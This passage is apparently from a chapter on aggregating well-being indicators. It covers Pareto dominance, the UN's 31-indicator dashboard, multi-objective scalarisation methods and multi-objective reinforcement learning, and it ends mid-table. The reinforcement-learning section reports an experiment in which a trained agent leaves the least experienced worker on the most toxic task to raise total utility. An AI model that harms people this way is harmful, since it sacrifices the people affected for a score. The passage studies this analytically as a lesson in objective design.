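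The structure of the protocol helps to explain this. Good feeding has only two criteria, hunger and thirst, so a bad thirst score greatly lowers the score for the whole principle. With the weights from the example above, a herd that scores 100 for hunger and 5 for thirst gets 24 for feeding, and it can't be rated excellent however well it scores on the other principles. Lameness shares a criterion with skin injuries, and that criterion is then combined with disease and pain, so a bad lameness result has more chances to be diluted before the final rule is applied.

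How well a criterion predicts a farm's class depends on how much farms differ on it, as well as on how strongly it affects the class. If nearly every farm had good drinkers, the thirst criterion would predict very little, though a farm that failed it would still lose its class. But the mismatch with the trained users' ranking is a serious problem for the protocol, since a farmer could gain a better class by installing and cleaning drinkers while many cows remained lame. Designers of such systems should change one measure at a time and see how far the final class moves, because this can't be determined from the weights at any single stage.

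## Ranking without a total: Pareto dominance and dashboards

A statistician who can't defend one set of weights doesn't have to calculate a total. One alternative is to rank two lives or countries only when every reasonable formula agrees on their order. Another is to publish a *dashboard*, a set of indicators shown side by side, and leave the judgement to readers.

### Accepting only what every set of weights supports

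Amartya Sen suggested the first of these and called it the *intersection approach*. It accepts a comparison only if every weighting scheme in the relevant set implies it (Brun and Tungodden, 2004, *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*). The researcher has to say which sets of weights are reasonable but doesn't have to choose one.

Suppose three futures are scored on health, relationships and material security: A (90, 20, 90), B (60, 60, 60) and C (80, 45, 70). People disagree about the weights but agree that no dimension should get more than 1.4 times the weight of another. Compared with B, A has 60 more points of health and security combined and 40 fewer of relationships. Even if relationships get 1.4 times the weight of each of the other two, the 40-point loss counts as only 56 points, so A ranks above B under every permitted set of weights. C also ranks above B under all of them, because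 it has 30 more points of health and security combined and only 15 fewer of relationships.

A ranks above C under some permitted weights and below it under others. A leads by 30 points on health and security combined, while C leads by 25 points on relationships, which can count for as much as 35 points of health or security. The approach therefore eliminates B and leaves A and C unranked, though they may still be comparable in Raz's sense.

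The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If *k* is the largest permitted ratio between two weights, one option ranks above another under every permitted set of weights when

total gains > k × total losses.

| Largest permitted ratio | Rankings that all the weights support |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | A above C above B |
| 1.4 | A above B, C above B |
| 1.8 | C above B |
| 2.5 | None |

With no limit on the ratio of weights, an option that is behind in even one dimension can always lose, because that dimension's weight may be enormous. Only an option that is behind in no dimension and ahead in at least one is sure to rank higher, so the intersection approach reduces to Pareto dominance for someone who won't rule out any positive weights.

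The approach still depends on how the researcher scales each dimension, as any weighted sum does. It also depends on which kinds of formula count as reasonable. A ratio of 1.4 rules B out, but B ranks first under the lowest-score rule. Anyone who considers that rule reasonable must therefore keep B as a candidate. Accepting more formulas can increase the number of unranked pairs but never reduce it.

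### How little dominance decides

Pareto dominance needs no weights at all, but it ranks very few pairs once there are many dimensions. Suppose two options have random scores, independent across dimensions and with no ties. The first option has a one in two chance of being ahead in any one dimension, so its chance of being ahead in all *n* is (1/2)ⁿ. The second option has the same chance. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore

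2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1 − n).

The chance that dominance ranks a given pair of countries is one in four with three independent indicators and about one in a billion with 31. The 193 member states of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so the chance that dominance would rank at least one of those pairs on 31 independent indicators is below one in 50,000.

Real indicators are correlated. Richer countries tend to have longer lives and cleaner water, so a country that is ahead on one indicator is probably ahead on others. Suppose scores follow bell curves and every pair of the *n* dimensions has a correlation of 0.5. The gap between two countries in each dimension then behaves like a random number for that dimension minus a random number shared by all dimensions, with all *n* + 1 numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve. The first country is ahead in every dimension only if the shared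 number is the smallest, and the second only if it is the largest. Each has a probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so the chance that one country dominates the other is 2 ÷ (*n* + 1).

| Dimensions | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 7 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 4 |
| 31 | about 1 in a billion | 1 in 16 |

Correlation makes an enormous difference, though even here dominance leaves 15 out of 16 pairs unranked with 31 dimensions.

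Negative correlation between scores makes dominance rarer. If three scores always add up to the same total, an option that is higher on one must be lower on another, so no option dominates any other. A government choosing how to spend a fixed budget is often close to this situation, because money spent on clinics can't be spent on schools. Dominance is therefore likely to be more useful for showing which countries are better off than for deciding what any one of them should do.

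Dominance also ignores the size of each gap. A country that is far ahead on 30 indicators and behind by a tenth of a point on the last doesn't dominate, even if that tenth is a measurement error. Adding an indicator can break a ranking this way, but it can't create one unless the two countries were tied on everything else. The intersection approach is less sensitive to small losses, since a tiny loss blocks a ranking only if some permitted set of weights makes it outweigh all the gains.

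### When people want different things

Within a single life, dominance is hard to object to, because someone who wants more of every dimension will always prefer the dominant option. Comparisons between people are harder, because people may care about the dimensions to different degrees.

Suppose Kate gives health twice the weight of relationships, while Leo does the reverse. A government can choose between two policies, which give them these scores for health and relationships:

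| | Kate | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (70, 30) | (30, 70) |
| Policy 2 | (32, 72) | (72, 32) |

Kate prefers policy 1 by 170 to 136 using her own weights, and Leo also prefers it using his. Under the *Pareto principle*, a policy is better if everyone prefers it, so policy 1 is better. But Leo's life under policy 2 has more of both goods than Kate's under policy 1, and Kate's life under policy 2 has more of both than Leo's under policy 1. Anyone who saw the amounts of each good without the names would conclude that policy 2 replaces each life with a better one.

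The same problem, if it is one, affects any index that applies one formula to everybody and whose total rises with each score. Such an index gives both lives under policy 2 a higher total than the lives they replace, so the national average rises even though both citizens are worse off by their own standards.

In the example, it is also impossible to say who is better off than whom. Kate prefers her own (70, 30) to (32, 72). Dominance puts Kate at (32, 72) above Leo at (30, 70). Leo prefers (30, 70) to (72, 32), and dominance puts Leo at (72, 32) above Kate at (70, 30). Each step looks reasonable, but together they form a cycle that starts and ends with Kate at (70, 30).

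Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that the problem is general. If even two people have slightly different preferences, no consistent ranking of distributions, even one that leaves most pairs undecided, can respect both unanimous preferences and dominance between lives compared without regard to who lives them.

They prove the same for a weaker principle, which approves of a transfer from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less, as long as the giver stays ahead. This is about as mild as a concern for equality can be. There is no conflict if everyone has identical preferences, or if only two people share a fixed stock of goods, but there is with three people. Considering only small reforms does not avoid the conflict, because it can arise among distributions that are nearly the same.

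Brun and Tungodden call a related problem the "indexing impasse". The political philosopher John Rawls wanted to compare people by an index of primary goods, such as income and liberties, but such an index generally conflicts with the Pareto principle. Sen thought part of the problem was that the index ignored citizens' own rankings of these goods, and he proposed the intersection approach as a remedy. Brun and Tungodden show that it doesn't resolve the conflict. Kate and Leo's case suggests why. Their weights differ, but both sets rank (72, 32) above (70, 30) and (32, 72) above (30, 70). The intersection approach keeps every comparison on which the weights agree, and these comparisons cause the conflict.

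### Ways out of the conflict

Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that giving one principle priority and using the other only to break ties also fails. Whichever principle comes first, the combined ranking still contains a cycle.

A second option is to keep people's preferences and give up dominance between different people, as equivalent income does. Suppose one person has €40,000 and a health score of 70, and would give up €1,000 for each extra point of health. Another has €39,000 and a score of 69, and would give up only €200 per point. With perfect health (a score of 100) as the reference, their equivalent incomes are €10,000 and €32,800. By this measure, the second person is much better off, despite being poorer and sicker.

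This may be right if the first person really does mind illness far more. But Fleurbaey and Maniquet report in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* that a ranking that respects individual preferences over several goods and includes even a minimal aversion to inequality must give absolute priority to the worst-off. Anyone who rejects absolute priority because it can require huge sacrifices for tiny gains will find this hard to accept.

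Fleurbaey and Trannoy propose a ranking that keeps a limited role for equality. They take a fixed bundle of resources, scale it up or down, and hypothetically share it out efficiently so that nobody has more of everything than anyone else. The value of a real distribution is the largest scale at which everyone would still be at least as happy with what they actually have as with their share of the scaled bundle. The ranking respects unanimous preferences, but somebody has to choose the fixed bundle, just as somebody has to choose a reference level of health for equivalent income.

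The remaining option is to keep dominance and set preferences aside. Fleurbaey and Trannoy accept this where information about preferences is unreliable or using it would be wrong. Their example is the black market in kidneys, which shows what poor people will accept for a kidney and what rich people will pay. Few would want a measure of social welfare to use those prices.

Their distinction seems right. Dominance is the safer guide when hardship may have taught someone to want little, and preferences are the better guide when people have made informed choices. The problem doesn't arise in comparing A, B and C, because the same person would live each of those lives.

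### Thirty-one indicators from the United Nations

In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of economic output. The group's *Counting What Counts*, released on 7 May 2026, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
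|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, the multidimensional poverty index |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data. The group warns that some violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and asks governments to monitor these in other ways.

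Some of the dashboard's indicators are themselves aggregates. The multidimensional poverty index is a weighted count of deprivations, and the Gini index reduces a distribution of incomes to one number. But the group doesn't combine all 31 indicators into a single total.

The Expert Group acknowledges that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show clearly whether a country is better off overall. It attributes part of GDP's influence to the appeal of a single, familiar figure, and people it consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. It therefore recommends developing a small number of headline indices and publishing them regularly alongside GDP. It doesn't specify the indices because its members couldn't agree on which to use, "despite extensive deliberations".

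The report describes two candidates. The first adjusts household income for inequality, raising the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it for the rest. The second starts with the same adjusted income and reduces it for each further dimension, such as health or environmental quality, that falls short of a benchmark like the global median. This resembles a floor with a penalty, and the penalty rate should reflect people's own preferences. The group says research already supplies such rates for health, measured by life expectancy, but not yet for some other dimensions.

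The group is cautious about aggregation because no method is universally accepted and different assumptions can produce very different results. Like Decancq and Lugo, it criticizes both equal and statistical weights. It also objects to some kinds of compensation. For example, a country could clear its forests, build factories with the proceeds and report that its total wealth had grown, which the group calls a "sustainability mirage". To guard against this, its dashboard tracks natural assets separately from produced ones and includes indicators of damage to the planet.

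Supporters of going beyond GDP still disagree about whether to use a headline number. In the articles Bizikova and Adhikari discuss, some authors think only a composite index can compete with GDP, while others warn against reducing well-being to a single figure. UN member states have started to discuss what to do with the recommendations. The United Nations (2026) lists an informal meeting on 29 June about the scope of the negotiations.

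### A dashboard at budget time

The United Kingdom already uses a multidimensional dashboard, as do Bhutan, Canada, Ecuador, Italy and New Zealand. The Expert Group says these frameworks last when governments build them into budgets and everyday administration, and cites Britain's use of well-being indicators in planning public spending. It also recommends learning from the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising and evaluating policies.

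Critics of dashboards have their best argument in budgeting. A dashboard can show that loneliness has risen while air quality has improved, but a finance ministry must still decide how much to spend on each, and any decision gives up some of one for some of the other. If no document states the rate of exchange, nobody outside the ministry can challenge it. The Expert Group itself lists cost-benefit analysis informed by well-being among the tools that governments need, and this analysis adds gains and losses into a total. Governments that use a dashboard therefore still calculate a total when they make the decision, often in a technical document that far fewer people read than the dashboard.

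A long list of indicators also lets politicians cite only the ones that support their case. Suppose each of 31 indicators is equally likely to improve or get worse in a given year, independently of the others. In about 97 percent of years, the government could name at least ten that improved and the opposition at least ten that got worse. Real indicators tend to move together, which makes such a split less likely, but in a mixed year both sides would still have many indicators to cite.

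Readers who settle the argument by counting improvements are using a formula without noticing it. A count gives every indicator the same weight and ignores how much each one changed. With the UN's list, the 14 indicators of current well-being would together have more than twice the weight of the six for sustainability, although the group never proposed that ratio.

Defenders reply that a dashboard keeps losses visible. If income and loneliness both rise, a composite index may go up, and most newspapers will report only that increase. A separate figure for loneliness gives lonely people and their advocates evidence they can cite. The Expert Group expects that using a dashboard in budgeting will reveal trade-offs that GDP hides, such as the one between higher output now and investment in health or education.

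The defenders are right about GDP, which leaves out most of these losses. Their argument is weaker against a composite index, because a statistical office can publish the index with its components, as UNDP does with the Human Development Index. People may still look only at the headline figure. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the figure doesn't stop a ministry from making trade-offs, and it makes those trade-offs harder to see.

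A statistical office that can't agree on weights could publish the dashboard and apply the intersection approach to each year's changes. After rescaling the indicators, it would add up the gains and the losses separately. If the gains came to 90 points and the losses to 30, the year was an improvement for anyone who gives every indicator less than three times the weight of any other. If the gains were 50 and the losses 45, the office could report that the verdict depends on the weights. The dashboard would still show each loss, and a minister who claimed that life had improved would have to say which weights the claim relies on.

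## Choosing one point on the Pareto front

A person who knows the gains and losses of each option still has to choose one. For example, three futures might have these scores for health, relationships and material security: A (90, 20, 90), B (60, 60, 60) and C (80, 45, 70). None dominates another, so the person needs some other way to choose. Engineers have the same problem when a design has several aims, and since the 1950s they have developed methods for picking one *efficient* option, meaning one that no available option dominates. The methods differ mainly in whether the person supplies weights, minimum levels or targets.

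### Maximising one dimension and bounding the rest

In the *ε-constraint method*, the person picks one dimension to maximise and sets the lowest acceptable level, ε, for each of the others:

maximise x₁ subject to xᵢ ≥ εᵢ for every other dimension i.

If the person maximises health and requires at least 40 for relationships and 50 for security, A does not meet the requirements, and C beats B with a health score of 80 to 60. Unlike a total with floors, this method gives no credit for relationships or security above these minimums.

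Maximising one dimension while setting minimum levels for the others can find options that no weighted sum selects. Suppose option X scores 90 for health and 20 for relationships, Y scores 20 and 90, and Z scores 50 and 50. No weights make Z win, but Z has the best health of the options that score at least 50 for relationships. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) gives the general result that an option is efficient if and only if it solves the problem whichever dimension the person maximises, when the minimum levels for the other dimensions equal the option's own scores.

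*A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) lists two weaknesses of this method. The bounds may rule out every option, as a bound of 95 for relationships would here. The method may also return a dominated option when options tie. If (50, 70) were available too, it would tie with Z on health, and the method could return either.

A small reward for exceeding the bounds breaks such ties:

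maximise x₁ + λ × (total surplus above the bounds).

With λ at 0.001 and a bound of 50, the option (50, 70) scores 50.02 and Z scores 50. *Efficient anytime algorithms to solve the bi-objective Next Release Problem* (2024), which applies the method to planning software releases, recommends a λ between 0.000001 and 0.001. With a larger λ, the method can skip efficient options. For example, if λ is above 0.75, Y's surplus of 40 points is enough for it to beat Z. If λ is too small, rounding errors in the software can lead the method to select dominated options.

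### Setting goals

In *goal programming*, the person sets a goal *g* for each dimension, and the computer finds the option closest to the goals:

minimise w₁|x₁ − g₁| + … + wₘ|xₘ − gₘ|.

In *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, Wierzbicki (1998) calls this idea psychologically appealing but points out a basic flaw. Suppose the goals are (55, 40, 55) and an option D has exactly those scores. Goal programming chooses D, although B and C both score higher in every dimension. Counting only shortfalls doesn't solve the problem, because B, C and D then tie at zero.

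The economist Herbert Simon argued that people often behave this way, forming aspiration levels and ending their search once they reach them. Wierzbicki accepts this as a description of people but wants software to do better. He compares goal programming to an office whose staff stop working when they learn that the boss's target is within reach.

One remedy is to set goals beyond anything available, so that moving closer to them always means improving something. Wierzbicki objects that goals lose much of their appeal if people can set only unrealistic ones.

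### Distance from an ideal

*Chebyshev scalarisation* (also spelled Tchebycheff) uses a target of this kind. The *ideal point* z is at least as good as the best available score in each dimension, and the method chooses the option whose largest weighted distance from it is smallest:

minimise the largest of wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ).

With an ideal of (100, 100) and equal weights, X is 80 points short on relationships, Y is 80 points short on health, and Z is 50 points short on both, so Z is chosen.

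*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) places the weighted sum and Chebyshev scalarisation at opposite ends of one family of methods. Each method raises the weighted distances to a power *p*, adds them and takes the *p*th root. When *p* is 1, the method makes the same choice as a weighted sum, and as *p* grows without limit, it approaches Chebyshev scalarisation. Z wins when *p* is above about 1.35, so selecting it doesn't require going all the way to Chebyshev scalarisation.

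The choice also depends on the ideal point. The table gives each future's largest distance from two ideals, with equal weights.

| Ideal point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 60, 90) | 40 | 30 | **20** |
| (100, 100, 100) | 80 | **40** | 55 |

Both ideals are reasonable. The first is the best score available in each dimension, and the second is the top of each scale. With the second, the method is the same as the lowest-score rule, so it selects B.

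When the ideal is based on the best available scores, adding an option can change the choice even if the new option isn't chosen itself. If a future E (10, 100, 10) becomes available, the ideal moves to (90, 100, 90). B's largest distance from the ideal is then 40 and C's is 55, so B replaces C, although E ranks joint last. Using the top of the scale as the ideal avoids this, but somebody has to decide where the scale ends.

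Any efficient option can win under some set of weights, provided the ideal is better than every option in every dimension. To select A with an ideal of (100, 100, 100), the person can weight each dimension by the inverse of A's distance from the ideal. A's distances are 10, 80 and 10, so the weights are in the ratio 8 : 1 : 8. A's weighted distances are then all 80, while the largest is 240 for C and 320 for B. An option could beat A only by being closer to the ideal, and therefore better, in all three dimensions.

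Like the lowest-score rule, this kind of rule can select a dominated option when there is a tie, such as (60, 60, 60) when (60, 90, 90) is available. Wierzbicki complained that a MATLAB toolbox used such a rule without warning its users.

### A small correction

The *augmented* form of Chebyshev scalarisation adds a small multiple, ρ, of the total distance:

minimise the largest of wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ) + ρ × (sum of all zᵢ − xᵢ).

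With an ideal of (100, 100, 100), weights of 1 and ρ = 0.001, the result is 40.12 for (60, 60, 60) and 40.06 for (60, 90, 90). Lower is better, so (60, 90, 90) ranks first. An improvement in any dimension now lowers the result, so a dominated option can never come first.

Wierzbicki's *achievement function* applies the same correction to aspiration levels *r*, which may be above or below what is available:

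maximise the smallest of (xᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ × (sum of all xᵢ − rᵢ).

With aspirations of (55, 40, 55), where goal programming stopped at D, the function scores D at 0, B at 5.03 and C at 5.045. C also scores highest with aspirations of (70, 50, 70), which no option meets, and falls short only on relationships, by five points. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) first divides each difference by a scale factor, so the choice of units still matters.

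Wierzbicki shows that, with this correction, an option can't win if another offers more than 1 + 1/ρ points in one dimension for each point lost in another. With ρ at 0.05 this limit is 21, so (60, 50) can't beat (59, 90), whatever the aspirations. He considers this an advantage, because people don't usually mind a tiny loss if it brings a large gain. Most people would probably agree, but someone who gives health lexical priority would not.

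When scores can take only separate values, such as whole numbers, a small enough ρ keeps the limit on trade-offs from ruling out any efficient option. For example, with three whole-number scores from 0 to 100, losing one point on one score can bring a gain of at most 200 points across the other two, so any ρ below 1/199 still allows every efficient option to be chosen.

| Method | What the person supplies | Can every efficient option win? | Can a dominated option win? |
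|---|---|---|---|
| ε-constraint | A main dimension and bounds | Yes | Yes, in a tie |
| Goal programming | Goals and weights | Yes, if the goals match it | Yes, if the goals are too low |
| Chebyshev | An ideal point and weights | Yes | Yes, in a tie |
| Augmented Chebyshev | An ideal point, weights and ρ | Yes, except at extreme exchange rates | No |
| Achievement function | Aspiration levels and ρ | Yes, except at extreme exchange rates | No |

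### Smoothing the kinks

Many computer programs improve an objective by following its gradient, the direction in which it improves fastest. Chebyshev scalarisation makes this difficult because it has a kink wherever the largest distance switches from one dimension to another. A program can zigzag across the kink, alternately improving health and relationships.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth function:

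minimise μ × log(sum of all exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ)/μ)).

When μ is small, the largest distance dominates the sum, so the result is close to the true maximum. In convex problems, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps with the smooth function and, in the worst case, about a hundred times as many with the original version. If all the weights are positive, the best option under the smooth function is always efficient, but in non-convex problems a program that follows gradients may stop before it finds that option.

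*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a large μ makes the objective behave like a weighted sum. With an ideal of (100, 100) and weights of one half, Z beats X and Y only if μ is below about 60. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every efficient option can win under some weights if μ is small enough.

They also tested how well different methods map a whole Pareto front, using six artificial problems and five engineering designs. The smooth version came closest to the true front on ten of the eleven. In another test, one neural network learned three tasks in analysing indoor images. On average, it performed 5.7 percent worse than separate networks for each task with the original Chebyshev method, and 8.5 percent better with the smooth one. But when a network had to predict 11 properties of molecules, even the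 smooth version did 58 percent worse than separate networks. Smoothing helps a program find good compromises, but it can't remove a conflict between the objectives.

The ideal point is also hard to set when nobody knows the best possible scores in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents, reports that smooth Chebyshev scalarisation was the most robust method on highly non-convex fronts, but its agents had to keep updating an estimate of the ideal point. These updates can change which option the agent is looking for, since C is the best option with one ideal point and B with another.

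*Few for Many* (2024) extends the method to choosing a small set of options that together serve many objectives. It scores each objective by the option in the set that serves it best. X and Y would be an excellent pair, because one scores 90 for health and the other 90 for relationships. This suits a clinic that can offer different treatments to different patients, but it doesn't suit one person choosing between lives, because they can't combine the health from one with the relationships from the other.

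### Seeing an option and revising the target

People often don't know what to aim for until they see what is possible. In an *interactive method*, they state a target, look at the option it produces and change the target. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, argued that this is closer to how people decide than answering questions about weights. He wrote that when he goes shopping, he knows he needs milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and he may add a toy if he has enough money.

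His procedure has four steps:

1. The computer finds the best score available in each dimension separately.
2. The person states an aspiration level for every dimension.
3. The computer returns an efficient option, along with others that it finds by shifting one aspiration level at a time.
4. The person accepts an option or revises the aspirations, and the computer searches again.

Suppose someone starts with aspirations of 90 for health, 60 for relationships and 90 for security, and the achievement function returns C (80, 45, 70). They want better relationships, so they change the aspirations to (70, 60, 60) and get B (60, 60, 60). They can now see that B has 15 more points for relationships than C, but 20 fewer for health and 10 fewer for security, and they may decide to return to C. This process is more useful in a design problem, which may have millions of options, than with three futures,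 which a person could compare by reading the list.

Wierzbicki proved that if the available scores form a convex set and each revision stays within certain limits, the gap between the aspirations and the returned option shrinks to zero. The person may still not end with the option they would like best. Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, say that the method doesn't necessarily aim at the best option under any utility function. Two people with the same values could therefore stop at different options if they start from different aspirations. The procedure in *A Combined Tchebycheff/Aspiration Criterion Vector Interactive Multiobjective Programming Procedure* reduces this risk by sampling the front more widely before the person starts to set aspirations.

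Low expectations are harder to correct. Someone who has been lonely for years might ask for (90, 10, 90), and the achievement function would return A, with a relationships score of 20. A is efficient, but Sen's worry about people who have learned to want little applies to aspirations as much as to survey answers.

Wierzbicki cites psychological studies which found that people struggle to judge more than seven to nine results at once, so the UN's 31 indicators would have to be grouped before such a session. He thinks people can take in a whole trend over time as a single item, which helps with questions such as how health should change over a decade.

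Newer tools are designed to make the process easier. *ParetoChat* uses a language model as its interface and lets users state ambitious targets, realistic minimums or a mixture of both. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) estimates the settings of an achievement function from the preferences a person states.

### The exchange rate at the chosen point

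A person can use most of these methods without ever stating an exchange rate, but the option they choose still implies one. Suppose the available combinations of health and relationships are those for which

health² + relationships² ≤ 100².

At (60, 80) on the quarter-circle Pareto front, gaining one more point of health means losing 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 points of relationships. Someone who prefers (60, 80) to the options on either side must value a point of health at 0.75 points of relationships there. At any higher value they would move towards health, and at any lower value towards relationships.

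Very different instructions lead to this same point:

| Method | Instruction that selects (60, 80) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights of 3 for health and 4 for relationships |
| ε-constraint | Maximise health with at least 80 for relationships |
| Chebyshev, ideal (100, 100) | Weights of 1 for health and 2 for relationships |
| Achievement function, with a negligible ρ | Aspirations of 70 for health and 90 for relationships |

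Only the weighted sum's weights give the exchange rate directly (3 ÷ 4 = 0.75). Reading the Chebyshev weights as an exchange rate would wrongly imply that health counts half as much as relationships at this point.

If the options are separate points, a choice gives only a range of rates. Someone who treats health and security equally and chooses C over A gives up 30 points of those two for 25 more of relationships, so on average they value a point of relationships at 1.2 points or more of health or security. Choosing C over B means they value it at 2 points or less. No constant rate can explain a choice of Z over both X and Y. Choosing Z over X means giving up 40 points of health for 30 of relationships, while choosing it over Y means giving up 40 points of relationships for 30 of health. Both choices are consistent for someone who values relationships highly when they have few and less when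 they have many.

A pluralist could object that the slope of the front describes the available options, not the person's values. This is partly right. Someone who accepts the first tolerable option may never have compared it with its neighbours, and someone who thinks the neighbours are on a par with it has no precise trade-off rate. But setting any minimum level still means accepting a rate. Here, a person who insists on at least 80 for relationships gives up about 1.33 points of health for the last point of relationships.

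Aspirations and bounds are often easier to state than exchange rates, and they can select options that weighted sums miss. But they make it easier to accept an unreasonable exchange rate by accident, much as UNDP did for Zimbabwe. Wierzbicki showed how to calculate the implied weights after a person accepts an option, and suggested telling them the result. If they learn that they are giving up five points of relationships for one point of health, they can lower their aspiration for health and search again.

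## Agents that learn from several rewards

A learning machine often has to find its options by trial and error, whereas someone choosing from a Pareto front usually knows what each option offers. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, or total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10 percent.

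In the multi-objective version, each step gives the agent a list of rewards, one per objective, such as (10, 0) for health and relationships. The return is also a list, and a scalarisation has to turn it into one number. Because outcomes depend on chance and build up over time, the designer also has to decide when to apply the scalarisation.

### Balance on average or in each life

Average scores can be good even when every possible life is lopsided, as with the coin flip between options X (90, 20) and Y (20, 90). If a policy yields (100, 0) or (0, 100) with equal chance, the geometric mean of the expected scores is 50, but the expected geometric mean is 0.

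If *G* is the list of returns, *u* the scalarisation and E the expected value, the two criteria are

u(E[G]) and E[u(G)].

Researchers call the first *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, which scalarises the rewards at every step and then adds up the results. All three give the same result if the scalarisation is a weighted sum, but otherwise the best policy can depend on which one is used. The table applies the geometric mean to three policies that each run for ten days.

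| Policy | Geometric mean of the expected totals | Expected geometric mean of the totals | Sum of the daily geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin once, then take (10, 0) every day or (0, 10) every day | **50** | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | **50** | **50** | 0 |
| Take (4, 4) every day | 40 | 40 | **40** |

Mertens and colleagues illustrate the first criterion with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average speed and power use. They illustrate the second with a patient who goes through a treatment once and gets one outcome. The third suits harms that depend on a single moment, such as car crashes, since many light bumps don't do the same harm as one violent collision.

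For well-being, the second criterion usually seems right, because each person lives only one of the possible lives. Yet *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes the first as the most common in the field. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that the first criterion promotes balance only "at the expectation level", so an algorithm whose results are described as balanced may not produce balanced results for any one person.

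Balance in each life is also harder to learn. Standard algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a policy into the reward now and the value of everything that follows. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) explains that a non-linear scalarisation of the totals doesn't split this way. An agent that has collected (60, 10) should choose (0, 10) over (10, 0), and one that has collected (10, 60) should do the reverse, even in identical surroundings. The agent therefore has to track its running totals.

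Designers often add small extra rewards as hints to speed up learning. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a non-linear scalarisation can distort the effect of these hints, and suggests treating them as a separate objective.

### An agent that sacrifices a worker

Mertens and colleagues tested the criteria on an invented workplace where three workers with different skills share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Each worker's utility falls along an S-shaped curve from almost 1 to almost 0 as the monthly dose rises, and is 0.5 at a dose of 400. An agent trained on the outcome of each month learned to rotate the workers, which kept each worker's monthly dose near 400. An agent trained on the average outcome protected two workers and sacrificed the least experienced. A third agent, trained on the product of daily, monthly and long-run utilities, sacrificed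 that worker even more.

The researchers ran each method only three times and call the experiment illustrative. The difference between the first two agents probably reflects the training algorithms more than the criteria. Under the formula for monthly utility, three workers at 400 get 0.5 each, a total of 1.5. Leaving the least experienced worker on the most toxic task all month gives the other two almost 1 each, a total of almost 2. Sacrificing that worker therefore scores higher under the monthly criterion too, so the agent that learned to rotate the workers seems to have missed the best policy under its own criterion.

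The sacrifice increases total utility because the curve is almost flat at high doses, so a higher dose barely lowers the utility of someone already far above 400. Multiplying the three workers' utilities instead of adding them would favour rotation, with a product of 0.125 against almost 0 for the sacrifice. The product that the third agent maximised didn't have this effect because it multiplied across timescales but still added across workers.

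### Is one reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, from perception to language, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". By reward they meant a single number, which they thought could represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They therefore saw multi-objective learning as a solution to special cases.

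Several researchers in multi-objective learning disagreed. They argued that a single reward is a special case of several rewards, a list with one entry. They also pointed out that animals respond to needs such as pain and hunger on different timescales, and that a single number can't represent some rankings, such as lexical priority. Their main concern was that even if maximising one reward did produce general intelligence, the result would be too likely to harm people.

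Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all require weighing several factors that may conflict. They recommended giving an agent a list of utilities and a non-linear rule for choosing actions.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligent behaviour, while their critics mostly ask what could make that behaviour acceptable. For example, a pebble-collecting machine might become very intelligent and still cause a disaster.

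### What one reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give formal results on the second question. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Their first theorem concerns rules that rank policies by their expected scores on several rewards. Suppose a single Markovian reward, with the same states, actions, probabilities and discount factor, ranks all policies exactly as such a rule does. Then some weighted sum of the original rewards also produces that ranking.

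Maximising the lowest expected score can rank policies in a way that no single reward can reproduce. Suppose two policies have expected scores of (100, 0) and (0, 100). The lowest score is 0 for both, but flipping a coin to choose between them gives expected scores of (50, 50), so the coin flip ranks higher than either policy. Under a single reward, if two policies have the same expected return, a coin flip between them has that expected return too, so it cannot rank higher.

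The theorem excludes most of the alternatives to a weighted sum, with some exceptions:

| Rule for expected scores | When one reward can express it |
|---|---|
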